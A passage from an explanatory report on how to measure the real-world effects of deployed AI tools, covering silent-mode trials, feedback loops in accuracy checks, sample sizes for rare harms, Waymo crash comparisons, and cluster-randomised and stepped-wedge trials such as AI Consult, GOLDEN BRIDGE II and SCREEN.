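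This gives the hospital the model's accuracy on its own patients and, as in Cull and colleagues' study, a list of the patients the model would have flagged while care was unchanged. Without that list, the hospital would know only which patients the model flagged after launch. The unflagged patients are generally healthier, so they make a poor comparison group.

The University of Pennsylvania ran its own sepsis predictor silently from January to June 2016 and evaluated live alerts from July 2016 to February 2017, according to van der Vegt and colleagues' list of studies. The two periods share only the calendar months of January and February, so a difference between them could be seasonal. A hospital can avoid this problem by showing alerts on some wards and hiding them on others at the same time, as the SCREEN trial did.

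Some clinicians will dislike hiding a warning about a patient who is getting worse. That would be a strong objection if the warnings were known to help, but the hospital is running the test because nobody knows whether they do. It can also agree in advance to end the silent period early if the model identifies many patients whom staff are missing.

Silent mode can't show how staff will respond to an alert. It also suits only systems that process a stream of cases automatically. A general-purpose assistant produces nothing until somebody asks it a question, so there is little to run in the background.

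### Accuracy after launch

Hospitals that skip silent mode can still measure accuracy once the alerts are live, but by then the alerts may be changing the outcomes the model is supposed to predict. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that predicts which patients with sepsis will develop low blood pressure in the next six hours. A doctor who sees the warning may give fluids and hydrocortisone, and if they work, the patient's blood pressure never drops. An accuracy check then counts a useful warning as a false alarm.

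The opposite can happen when the response does harm. For example, a model might predict which of 1,000 patients will die and flag 100 of them. Doctors at one hospital might treat the flagged patients sooner, while doctors at another take the warning as a sign that further treatment is futile. The figures below are invented and exaggerate both effects to make them easy to see.

| | Silent mode | Live, treated sooner | Live, treatment withheld |
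|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the 100 flagged patients | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| Deaths among the other 900 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All deaths | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Alerts that look correct | 40% | 10% | 60% |
| Deaths that the model flagged | 80% | 50% | 86% |
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

A manager who monitored only accuracy would switch off the model that had prevented 30 deaths and keep the one that had caused 20.

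van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a more realistic case. A medical centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, because of the side effects, and reserves it for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients it would have helped. They die sooner still, and the model continues to look accurate.

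The paper also proves when a change in AUROC indicates harm, for a simple setting in which the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups. A falling AUROC means the model helped if no one received the treatment before and doctors now give it to high-risk patients. It means harm if everyone received the treatment before and only high-risk patients still do, because the low-risk patients now fare worse and are harder to tell apart from the rest. An analyst therefore has to know who received which treatment before launch, which is another reason to record the steps of the work.

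A similar result holds for calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk. In a well-calibrated model, a fifth of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event. In the same setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch cannot have changed any group's outcomes. Either the hospital treated everyone as before, or the changes in treatment did not affect outcomes.

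van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that feedback could throw new light on the Epic model's low score in Michigan. It probably explains little of it, since the model caught only a third of the recorded cases there. For it to have caught even 60% of cases in the absence of feedback, doctors responding to alerts would have had to prevent about 1,700 further cases, or two-thirds of those that the model correctly foresaw.

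Other declines are harder to interpret. Van der Vegt and colleagues report that a sepsis predictor at the Mayo Clinic correctly left 96% of sepsis-free patients unflagged before launch, but only 80% afterwards. Part of that fall may come from flagged patients whose sepsis was prevented, but the review lists no silent trial of the tool that could show how much.

Hospitals can continue to measure accuracy after launch by hiding a random share of alerts. This denies some patients a warning, so it becomes hard to justify once there is good evidence that the warnings help. Feng and colleagues also discuss adjusting statistically for who received treatment, which hides no alerts but relies on assumptions about how doctors chose whom to treat.

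### Four million people per group

Some harms matter a great deal but are too rare for one organisation to measure. A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each of two equal groups:

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the rate of the harm without the AI system and d is the difference the evaluator wants to detect. The 16 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level.

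Suppose a dangerous drug reaction affects 1 in 10,000 patients, and an AI tool that advises on prescriptions raises the rate by 20%. Then p is 0.0001 and d is 0.00002, so n is 16 × 0.0001 × 0.9999 ÷ 0.00002², or about four million people in each group. They would have about 400 reactions without the tool and 480 with it. The number needed falls quickly for more common harms:

| Rate without the tool | People per group to detect a 20% rise |
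|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3,600 |
| 1 in 100 | 40,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 400,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 million |

Detecting a larger effect takes fewer people. If the tool doubled the rate of the drug reaction, about 240,000 people per group would be enough (using the average of the two rates for p). Giving the tool to whole clinics at a time raises all these numbers, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes.

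A long baseline can reduce the number of people needed. If many years of records establish the old rate almost exactly, chance affects only the new rate, so the 16 in the formula becomes 8 and two million people with the tool are enough. This assumes that the old rate would have stayed the same without the tool.

Most organisations should therefore count a more common event that can lead to the harm. If 1 in 100 prescriptions contains a dangerous combination of drugs, which a pharmacist usually catches, comparing 40,000 prescriptions from before launch with 40,000 from after it could reveal a 20% rise. The substitute has to be closely tied to the harm, since a tool might add many trivial errors while removing a few deadly ones. Organisations should still record the rare harm in the baseline, because they can pool their counts and reviewers can examine each case to see whether the AI's advice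 contributed.

It also helps to study only the people the tool could affect. Suppose a model flags a tenth of a hospital's patients, and its alerts reduce deaths among them from 10% to 8%. Among the others, 1% die with or without alerts. Across the whole hospital, deaths fall from 1.9% to 1.7%, and detecting that change would take about 75,000 patients in each period. If the hospital compares only flagged patients, it needs 3,600 in each period, out of 36,000 patients. It can make that comparison only if it ran the model in silent mode before launch.

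### Driverless cars

Much of the baseline for driverless cars existed before the first launch, because US police had long recorded human drivers' crashes and governments had estimated how far people drive. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, compares its cars with those records. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 crashes that injured anyone per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 expected of average human drivers in the same areas. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, or about three instead of an expected 58.

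Chance can't explain gaps of that size. Human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities, so their crash rate is known almost exactly, and nearly all the statistical uncertainty is in Waymo's rate. It is harder to establish that the two sets of records include the same kinds of events.

Waymo must tell the federal road safety regulator about any contact that causes damage or injury, however slight. Human drivers often don't call the police, and the regulator estimates that 60% of their property-damage crashes and 32% of their injury crashes go unreported. Waymo therefore concentrates on injuries and raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. If it does this by dividing by 0.68, the uncorrected human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower. Waymo's rate of crashes in which an airbag went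 off is also 82% lower, and that comparison uses no such correction.

For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, had coders read the companies' crash descriptions. The coders judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police, and answered yes or maybe for only 22% of incidents. By this measure, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers in the same areas and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

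The two analyses differ most over San Francisco. The institute's figure there was 35%, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Waymo's figure for injury crashes in San Francisco is 90%, its best in any city. The institute included crashes without injuries, which explains some of the difference. San Francisco police may also record fewer minor crashes between human drivers than police elsewhere, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary by location.

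Even measures that seem objective can mean different things for automated and human-driven cars. Researchers often treat a tow as a sign of a serious crash, but companies also tow automated cars with slight damage if the cars can't resume driving by themselves. Jang (2026, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*) examined federal reports from all operators of automated cars and found 791 crashes in which a truck towed only the automated car and 159 in which the other vehicle needed a tow.

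Empty cars complicate the injury figures too. About 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with nobody inside, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person who could be hurt. Among crashes above a minimum severity, someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human-driven ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Whether to adjust for this depends on the question, because empty cars help a city that wants fewer injuries per mile but not a passenger deciding whether to take a driverless taxi.

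The crash descriptions are also incomplete. Jang used a language model to judge which crashes people would have reported to the police. The model wrongly ruled out 46% of the crashes whose reports named a police agency in their data fields, because the companies' descriptions did not mention the police. The institute's coders relied on similar descriptions, so they may also have missed some of Waymo's crashes.

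Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have better safety features, it had 86% and 90% fewer. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, an insurers' trade group, still wants more data on losses before its members price automated miles differently.

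These disputes leave the size of Waymo's advantage uncertain, but none comes close to reversing it on the city streets where its cars have driven most. Crash records don't capture every safety problem, though. Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, argue in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that a ride can go badly wrong without a collision. Police crash records contain no baseline for, say, how often human taxi drivers leave passengers somewhere unsafe.

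## How does randomising whole clinics, schools or teams work?

A cluster-randomised rollout randomly assigns whole groups, such as clinics, schools or teams, instead of individuals. This limits contamination, which occurs when people counted as not having an AI system use it or a similar one. If one doctor has an AI tool, for example, the doctor next door can ask what it suggested or pick up habits that came from it. Human drivers learn little from a Waymo in the next lane, so they make a fairly clean comparison group.

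Contamination would be worse if individual patients were randomised. A clinician who has read the tool's advice about one feverish child will still remember it when treating another who is in the control group. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) therefore randomised clinicians instead. The trial took place at 16 primary care facilities in and around Nairobi, Kenya, all run by the company Penda Health. Most of the care there comes from clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of them to use a tool called AI Consult and 51 to continue with the usual electronic record. AI Consult sends what the clinician types to a language model, GPT-4o, and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the clinician can ignore.

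Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, recommend randomising groups only where necessary. They point out that contamination predictably makes the tool's benefit look smaller. If 10% of control patients get the full benefit of the tool, the measured difference shrinks by 10%, and a trial needs 1/0.9², or 1.23, times as many patients to detect it. Randomising groups often increases the number of patients needed by more than that.

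### What a group is worth

How much precision a trial loses by randomising groups depends on the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, the share of the variation in an outcome that lies between groups instead of within them. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes because they live in the same area and are treated according to the same clinician's habits. If ρ is 0, they are no more alike than any other patients. If ρ is 1, all of a clinician's patients have the same outcome, so 94 of them provide no more information than one.

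Between those extremes, a trial needs more people than one that randomises individuals, by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

m is the number of people in each group. The 1 stands for a person's own variation, and (m − 1)ρ stands for the variation that person shares with the other m − 1 members.

The Kenyan trial enrolled 9,691 patients, or about 94 per clinician. *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* reports a median ρ of 0.01 in 17 primary care trials. With that value, the design effect is 1 + 93 × 0.01 = 1.93, so the 9,691 patients gave about as much information as 5,000 independent ones. Even a ρ this small means that, for an outcome that affects 2% of patients, clinicians' underlying rates have a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points.

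Agweyu and colleagues had assumed a design effect of 1.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.006. This was probably close, because the confidence interval around their main result is about as wide as a design effect of 1.4 would make it.

The table shows why they did not randomise whole facilities. Its last column shows how many independent people would provide as much information as one group.

| Group | People per group | ρ | Design effect | Independent people |
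|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Kenyan clinician's patients | 94 | 0.01 | 1.93 | 49 |
| A Kenyan facility's patients | 606 | 0.01 | 7.05 | 86 |
| A school's pupils (test scores) | 500 | 0.20 | 100.8 | 5 |

A group can never provide more information than 1/ρ independent people, however many people it contains. When ρ is 0.01, that limit is 100 patients. The trial aimed to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which requires about 4,700 independent patients. If ρ was also 0.01 between facilities, 16 facilities could never have provided the equivalent of more than 1,600, however long the trial ran. Hemming and Taljaard therefore advise randomising the smallest units possible without too much contamination, and adding more groups rather than more people per group.

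Schools are harder still. The US What Works Clearinghouse recommends the ρ of 0.20 for test scores, according to *Protocol for a systematic review*. ρ depends on the outcome and on who measures it. In five UK trials, *Patterns of intra-cluster correlation coefficients in school-based cluster randomised controlled trials* found values mostly below 0.04 when pupils reported on their own social and emotional wellbeing, but up to 0.2 between classrooms when teachers reported on it. One teacher often rates a whole class, so a strict or generous teacher makes all the pupils look alike.

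### What AI Consult changed

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers telephoned patients after three and 14 days, and a panel of family doctors judged each possible failure. Neither the researchers nor the panel knew which patients' clinicians had the tool.

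Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinician and facility, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the tool (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the difference was not statistically significant.

The notes did improve with the tool. In the panel's review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the recorded diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. But clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the notes may have improved more than the treatment did. Agweyu and colleagues therefore go a little too far in treating the ratings as strong evidence of better care. Measures closer to treatment showed no clear gain. Among feverish patients, for example, clinicians handled antibiotics correctly in 42% of cases with the tool and 46%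 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. The panel examined 1,000 red-alert cases and rated the tool's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%.

### Worse in the totals, better after adjustment

The raw percentages slightly favour the control group, while the adjusted result favours the tool. Both can be correct if the tool's patients came disproportionately from facilities where treatment fails more often. In this invented example, the tool cuts failures by a fifth at each of two clinics:

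| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) |
| Clinic B | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

Patients at the Kenyan facilities were also unevenly split between the two groups. At Kawangware, 329 of the 353 patients saw a clinician with the tool, while at Pipeline 90 of 675 did. The trial's statistician randomised clinicians in blocks of four, six or eight, which kept the two groups about equal in size overall but not at each facility. A few clinicians with many failures could have had a similar effect on the totals.

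*CRT-Estimands Framework* explains that an odds ratio within groups can differ from the overall odds ratio even when the groups are balanced. But that difference is tiny for an outcome this rare and can't turn apparent harm into apparent benefit, so uneven groups are the more likely cause.

Adjusting for facility is right, but the result then depends on a statistical model. The model estimates that the tool led to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The raw difference was about 1.5 more failures per 1,000, just outside that range. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 facilities. This is weaker support than it sounds, because their model pulls each facility's estimate towards the overall average.

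### Clinicians under one roof

Randomising clinicians who share a building carries some risk of contamination. AI Consult needed a personal login, and clinicians saw patients in separate rooms, but they could still talk between appointments. A configuration error also gave some control clinicians temporary access to the tool, affecting 45 visits. Neither problem is likely to have hidden a large benefit. If the control group had received a fifth of the benefit, the true effect would be about six fewer failures per 1,000 instead of the five measured.

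Earlier use of AI may matter more. Penda Health had previously tested an almost identical tool in a study of 40,000 visits, so some control clinicians may already have learned from it. If so, the trial underestimated how much the tool helps a clinician who has never used one.

Some patients also saw more than one clinician. The analysis left out 306 who had seen clinicians from both groups and 254 who had seen several from the same group. Some of them switched because of a shift change, but others had come back for a follow-up review. A patient who returned because the treatment hadn't worked might well have seen a different clinician, so the exclusions may have removed some of the failures the trial was meant to count. The analysis included only 196 failures, so a few dozen more could have changed the result. Counting every patient under the first clinician they saw would have avoided these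 exclusions.

### What the null result rules out

A result that is not statistically significant can still usefully rule out some effects. AI Consult advises on thousands of diagnoses, and if the adjustment is sound, it is unlikely to have caused more than about one extra treatment failure per 1,000 patients.

The upper limit on the benefit is less clear. The odds ratio's interval ends at 0.55, just short of the halving that the trial was designed to detect. But 13 fewer failures per 1,000, compared with the control group's 20, would be more than a halving. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest, which fits their best estimate, though the trial doesn't firmly exclude a large one. They partly blame a lower failure rate than expected, but their plan assumed 2% in the control group and the actual rate was 2.0%. The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect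 of about a quarter.

The trial provided very little evidence about the worst outcomes. Fourteen patients in the group with the tool went to hospital or died, compared with 17 in the group without it, and the confidence interval runs from 70% lower odds to almost double. A trial would need about 100,000 people per group to detect a 20% fall from a rate of 0.35%, before allowing for clustering. In NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, adds that many patients in primary care have conditions that clear up by themselves, so even much better decisions may barely change their outcomes.

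### How a baseline helps a randomised trial

When only a few groups are randomised, the split can easily be uneven. Penda Health could have avoided its uneven split by randomising clinicians within each facility, so that about three of the six or seven at each got the tool.

That approach, called stratification, breaks down when there are several characteristics to balance. Kristunas, Grayling and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the gap*, give the example of ten emergency departments that differ in size, in whether they have a mental health team and in access to urgent follow-up. Those three characteristics define eight categories, and only two of the categories contain more than one department. The alternative is covariate-constrained randomisation:

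1. A computer lists every way to divide the departments into two groups of five. There are 252.
2. It scores each division by how much the two groups differ in their average characteristics.
3. The researchers discard the divisions with the worst scores.
4. Chance picks one of those that remain.

In simulations, Kristunas and colleagues found that dividing the groups in a balanced way raised the chance of detecting a real effect by up to 20 percentage points compared with the worst-balanced divisions. The gain over an average random division is small, so the method mainly protects against an unlucky one. Balancing helps only with characteristics that strongly predict the outcome, and adjusting for weak ones can lower the chance of detecting an effect by as much as good balance raises it. The outcome itself, measured in each group before launch, is often the best characteristic to balance.

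The same baseline can then reduce the uncertainty in the results. Suppose a trial randomises schools, and the correlation between schools' average test scores in one year and the next is 0.8. Adjusting for the earlier averages removes 0.8², or 64%, of the variation between the later ones, so 36 schools can give results as precise as 100 would without the adjustment. This matters most where ρ is high, because a baseline predicts lasting differences between groups well.

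A baseline would have done little for the Kenyan clinicians. With 94 patients and a failure rate of 2%, each had about two failures, and whether a clinician has one or three is mostly luck. *Optimal design of cluster randomised trials with continuous recruitment* (Hooper and Copas, 2021) gives a rule of thumb for trials that must divide a fixed period between baseline and follow-up: a baseline isn't worth the time if m × ρ is about 1 or less. For the clinicians it was 0.94. If the trial had randomised facilities, m × ρ would have been about 6, and using up to half of the period for a baseline would have been worthwhile. Existing records take no time from the trial, so they are worth using either way.

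### Fewer strokes in 77 Chinese hospitals

A larger trial, GOLDEN BRIDGE II, did find a benefit for patients (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026, *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality*). It covered 21,603 people with ischaemic stroke, the kind caused by a blocked blood vessel. Thirty-eight hospitals received software that analyses brain scans, classifies the cause of the stroke and recommends treatment, while 39 continued as usual.

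Within three months, 2.9% of patients in the hospitals with the software had a new vascular event (another stroke, a heart attack or death from vascular disease), compared with 3.9% in the other hospitals. The hazard ratio, which compares how fast events occurred in the two groups, was 0.74, with a confidence interval from 0.58 to 0.93. After a year the rates were 4.0% and 5.5%.

The estimated reduction is about a quarter, similar to the estimate for AI Consult. GOLDEN BRIDGE II's result was statistically significant largely because the trial had 736 events, compared with 196 for AI Consult. It also studied people at high risk of the event the software was meant to prevent, whereas AI Consult had to help with complaints ranging from fevers to back pain.

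Disability and deaths from all causes did not differ significantly. The published paper does not support the fall in deaths that NeuroNews International's *AI-based clinical decision support system reduces new vascular events and mortality* (2025) reported when the team presented the trial at a conference. Patients could join up to seven days after their stroke, when much of the damage was already done, which helps explain the result for disability. Preventing a new event in one patient in 100 could also lower the share with a disability by one percentage point at most.

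There are still reasons for caution. Performance on recommended care rose only from 89.8% to 91.4%, which seems little for such a large drop in events. According to BMJ Group's *Offers a more efficient and scalable method for improving stroke care*, doctors with the software also received training, so the trial measured the combined effect of both. Staff knew which group their hospital was in when they enrolled patients, so they might have unintentionally enrolled slightly different patients in each group.

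Hemming and Taljaard consider this kind of recruitment a more serious threat than contamination because nobody can predict which way it will bias the result. Baseline measurements of patients can reveal it. *Baseline testing in cluster randomised controlled trials* (Bolzern, Mitchell and Torgerson, 2019) describes a trial with biased recruitment in which the two groups differed on five of ten characteristics by far more than chance would explain. The safest remedy is to enrol people before randomisation. A school can do this with its existing pupils, but a hospital can't enrol future stroke patients because it doesn't know who they will be. It can instead use its records to count every eligible patient.

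### When there are only a few groups

Suppose a company wants to test an AI assistant in six offices, three with it and three without. There are 20 ways to choose the three. Even if the three offices with the assistant all do better than the other three, chance alone would produce a split that extreme, in either direction, in 2 of the 20 cases. The smallest possible P value is therefore 0.10, so no result could reach the usual threshold of 0.05, even with a thousand staff in each office. With eight offices, there are 70 ways to choose four, and the smallest possible P value is 2/70, or about 0.03. This is why Hemming and Taljaard give eight groups as the minimum, though they recommend many more.

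Common statistical models can hide the problem. They rely on an estimate of how much groups naturally vary, and the standard versions treat that estimate as exact, even though six groups give only a rough one. Kahan, Forbes and colleagues (2016) simulated trials of treatments that had no effect in *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials*. With six groups, one common method found a significant effect in 18.5% of trials and another in more than 8%, when the correct rate was 5%.

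They also reanalysed a real trial of blood transfusion with 936 patients in six hospitals. The P value was below 0.001 when they ignored the grouping by hospital and 0.01 with uncorrected models, but between 0.04 and 0.15 with methods suited to so few groups. Of 99 published trials they reviewed, 64 were at risk of this kind of error. Hemming and Taljaard advise correcting for this whenever there are fewer than about 40 groups. The company would do better still to randomise 60 teams within its six offices, if the teams work separately enough.

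### Too slow for software?

Developers often object that the software tested in a trial is obsolete by the time the results are published. GOLDEN BRIDGE II enrolled its first patient in January 2021 and published its results in March 2026. AI Consult ran on a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and far more capable models were available when the paper came out in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues accept the point and call their results a "temporal benchmark".

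But the Kenyan trial itself was quick. It enrolled all its patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025, and the last follow-up was due two weeks later. The journal received the paper in December and published it six months later. An organisation testing a tool for its own use doesn't have to wait for publication, and could have an answer within about four months of starting.

A trial can also randomise access to a product that keeps improving, as long as researchers log which version each clinician had on each day. The trial then measures the effect of having the product over those months, which is what a buyer gets. Some findings will still apply after the model is replaced. For example, clinicians who fully follow one red alert in five may respond to a better model's alerts in much the same way.

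Measuring effects on rare outcomes is still slow because it requires many patients. At the Kenyan trial's pace, enrolling 100,000 patients would take almost two and a half years. Ten networks the size of Penda Health could enrol that many in three months. A network unwilling to leave half its clinicians without the tool could give it to all of them in a random order.

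## How does a stepped-wedge rollout turn a gradual launch into an experiment?

Organisations often launch software in stages because their trainers cannot teach every group at once. Guidance from NIH, the main US agency for medical research, lists phased staff training as one reason for using a stepped-wedge rollout. Choosing the order of the groups at random adds little work, and it makes the groups still waiting a fair comparison for those that already have the system.

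This schedule covers four groups of clinics over five periods of equal length:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | No AI | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Group B | No AI | No AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Group C | No AI | No AI | No AI | AI | AI |
| Group D | No AI | No AI | No AI | No AI | AI |

Period 1 is a baseline for every group. In period 3, groups A and B have the system while C and D do not, and the order in which groups received it was random. Evaluators can therefore compare each group with its own earlier results and with other groups in the same months.

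Hussey and Hughes (2007), in *Design and analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, set out the standard way to analyse such a schedule. They found that the chance of detecting an effect depends little on how much the groups differ from one another, because each group serves partly as its own control. In a trial that gives the system to half the groups, by contrast, lasting differences between groups can greatly increase the sample size needed. They also found that a trial with more steps is more likely to detect an effect, mainly because it measures outcomes more often.

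### The standard model

Hussey and Hughes split each group's average outcome in each period into five parts:

outcome = overall mean + period effect + group effect + treatment effect + error

In symbols, for group i in period j, this is Yᵢⱼ = μ + βⱼ + αᵢ + θXᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ. The last column below shows how the parts might add up if 7.0% of group C's prescriptions contained an error in period 4.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
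|---|---|---|
| μ, overall mean | The typical error rate | 8.0 |
| βⱼ, period effect | Whatever raises or lowers the rate everywhere in that period, such as the season or a secular trend | −1.0 |
| αᵢ, group effect | How far this group's rate is usually above or below the others' | +0.5 |
| θXᵢⱼ, treatment effect | X is 1 if the group has the system and 0 if it doesn't, and θ is the system's effect | −0.6 |
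| eᵢⱼ, error | What remains, mostly chance | +0.1 |

Nobody observes these parts separately, so statistical software estimates them by finding the values that best fit all 20 cells of the schedule. The organisation wants to know θ. The model estimates each period effect freely, which makes it a fixed effect. It treats the group effects as random effects, meaning draws from a bell-shaped distribution, and this pulls the estimates for unusual groups towards the average.

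The model also assumes that all groups would have followed the same trend without the system, and that the system's effect is immediate and constant. Both assumptions can fail when hospitals launch AI tools.

### A trend that resembles an effect

The period effects are essential because the share of groups with the system grows over time. In the schedule above, the ten cells with AI fall in period 4 on average, and the ten without it in period 2. Suppose the system has no effect, but the error rate drops by half a point every period in all the clinics. A simple comparison of the cells with and without AI would then show an error rate one point lower with AI.

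Including period effects solves this problem, because a drop that all the groups share in period 3 goes into β₃, not θ. But Hemming and colleagues, who reanalysed the trial of midwives' training, note that a significant number of published stepped-wedge trials did not adjust for secular trends.

### An alert on 45 Saudi wards

The SCREEN trial tested a sepsis alert at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. The alert used a simple rule rather than machine learning, and went off when a patient showed at least two of three signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state) within 12 hours. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how well a machine-learning model would identify patients, but it is the largest randomised test in this report of what happens when hospitals start showing staff such alerts.

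*Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2021) describes how the alert first ran in silent mode on 45 wards. After a two-month baseline, the hospitals revealed it on five more wards at the start of each period, in random order, so there were nine sequences of wards and ten periods. Staff on each ward received training before the switch, and managers could see how quickly nurses and doctors acknowledged alerts.

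The researchers used the hospitals' earlier records to plan the trial. Between July 2018 and June 2019, 3.13% of ward patients died in hospital within 90 days. The rule would have flagged 18.3% of patients, and 8.16% of those died, compared with 2% of the others. They calculated from these figures that the alert might plausibly reduce deaths by about a fifth, and that they would need 65,250 patients to detect a reduction of that size.

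Covid-19 arrived a few months after the trial began in October 2019. Admissions fell by more than half at the peak, so the researchers extended two periods from two months to three. The hospitals set some wards aside for covid patients and turned others into intensive care units, which the researchers excluded from the analysis while they served that purpose.

Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, report results for 60,055 patients. Within 12 hours of an alert, flagged patients were 1.30 times as likely to have a lactate test if staff could see the alert, and 2.17 times as likely to have a doctor order intravenous fluids. Deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower after adjustment. The website Critical Care Reviews lists the raw percentages beside the adjusted results:

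| Outcome | Alert visible | Alert hidden | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93) |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78 to 0.94) |
| New drug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.99) |
| Emergency call, usually for a cardiac arrest | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.50) |
| New dialysis or similar kidney treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11 to 1.31) |
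| New *C. difficile* (a gut infection that often follows antibiotics) | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03 to 1.65) |

The first two ratios are relative risks and the rest are odds ratios, but the two measures are nearly the same for outcomes this rare.

### Equal death rates, and a 15% reduction

The raw death rates were almost identical, so the whole benefit comes from the adjustment. Raw comparisons are misleading in a stepped wedge because most patients with the visible alert came later. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* calls the benefit "minuscule" and uses the raw figures to put it at one death prevented per 1,000 patients, but the raw death rate was 0.1 point higher with the alert.

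Later patients in SCREEN were also at higher risk. Covid was present at admission in 11.8% of patients on wards with the visible alert and 5.2% of the others. If the adjusted result is right, 3.7% of patients on the alert wards would have died without the alert, about 0.6 percentage points more than died on the other wards. Covid alone would explain that gap if it raised a patient's risk of death by nine percentage points, which is believable for hospital patients in 2020 and 2021.

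The size of the benefit is harder to believe. According to Critical Care Reviews, the adjusted result amounts to one death prevented for every 206 patients screened. The rule would flag about 30 of those 206. By the raw percentages, the visible alert led to two or three more of the 30 receiving fluids within 12 hours, and two or three more receiving new antibiotics at some point on the ward. So few extra treatments would rarely save a life. The alert may also have sped up treatment that some patients would have received later anyway, and the training may have improved care for patients the rule never flagged. Still, a reduction in deaths well below 15% would fit these figures better.

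The result also depends on how the model handles time. The analysis plan treats periods as random effects. A reviewer suggested this to Hussey and Hughes, but they kept fixed effects because they wanted to control for whatever trends occurred during a trial. Random effects pull the estimates for unusual periods towards the average, so part of a trend can be mistaken for an effect of the alert. The analysis would then understate the alert's benefit if patients were becoming sicker in ways that the covid adjustment missed, and overstate it if care was improving on every ward, perhaps because all five hospitals ran a sepsis awareness campaign at the start.

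Covid waves may also have reached the five hospitals at different times, which would break the assumption that every ward followed the same course. The researchers did not randomise wards within each hospital, so one hospital could have had more early wards than another. Estimating separate period effects for each hospital would be a useful check.

If the adjusted figure for deaths is accepted, there is reason to take the harms seriously too, since the estimates for both come from similar models. More antibiotics could explain the additional gut infections. The increase in dialysis is harder to explain. Patients whom the alert saved may have lived long enough to need it, but covid also damages kidneys, and the adjustment may not have fully removed covid's effect.

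Sensible Medicine reasonably criticizes the trial for counting only deaths in hospital. A patient who went home and died a week later counted as a survivor. Stays were slightly shorter with the visible alert, which would lower the count of deaths in hospital a little even if the alert saved nobody.

### AI scribes in Wisconsin

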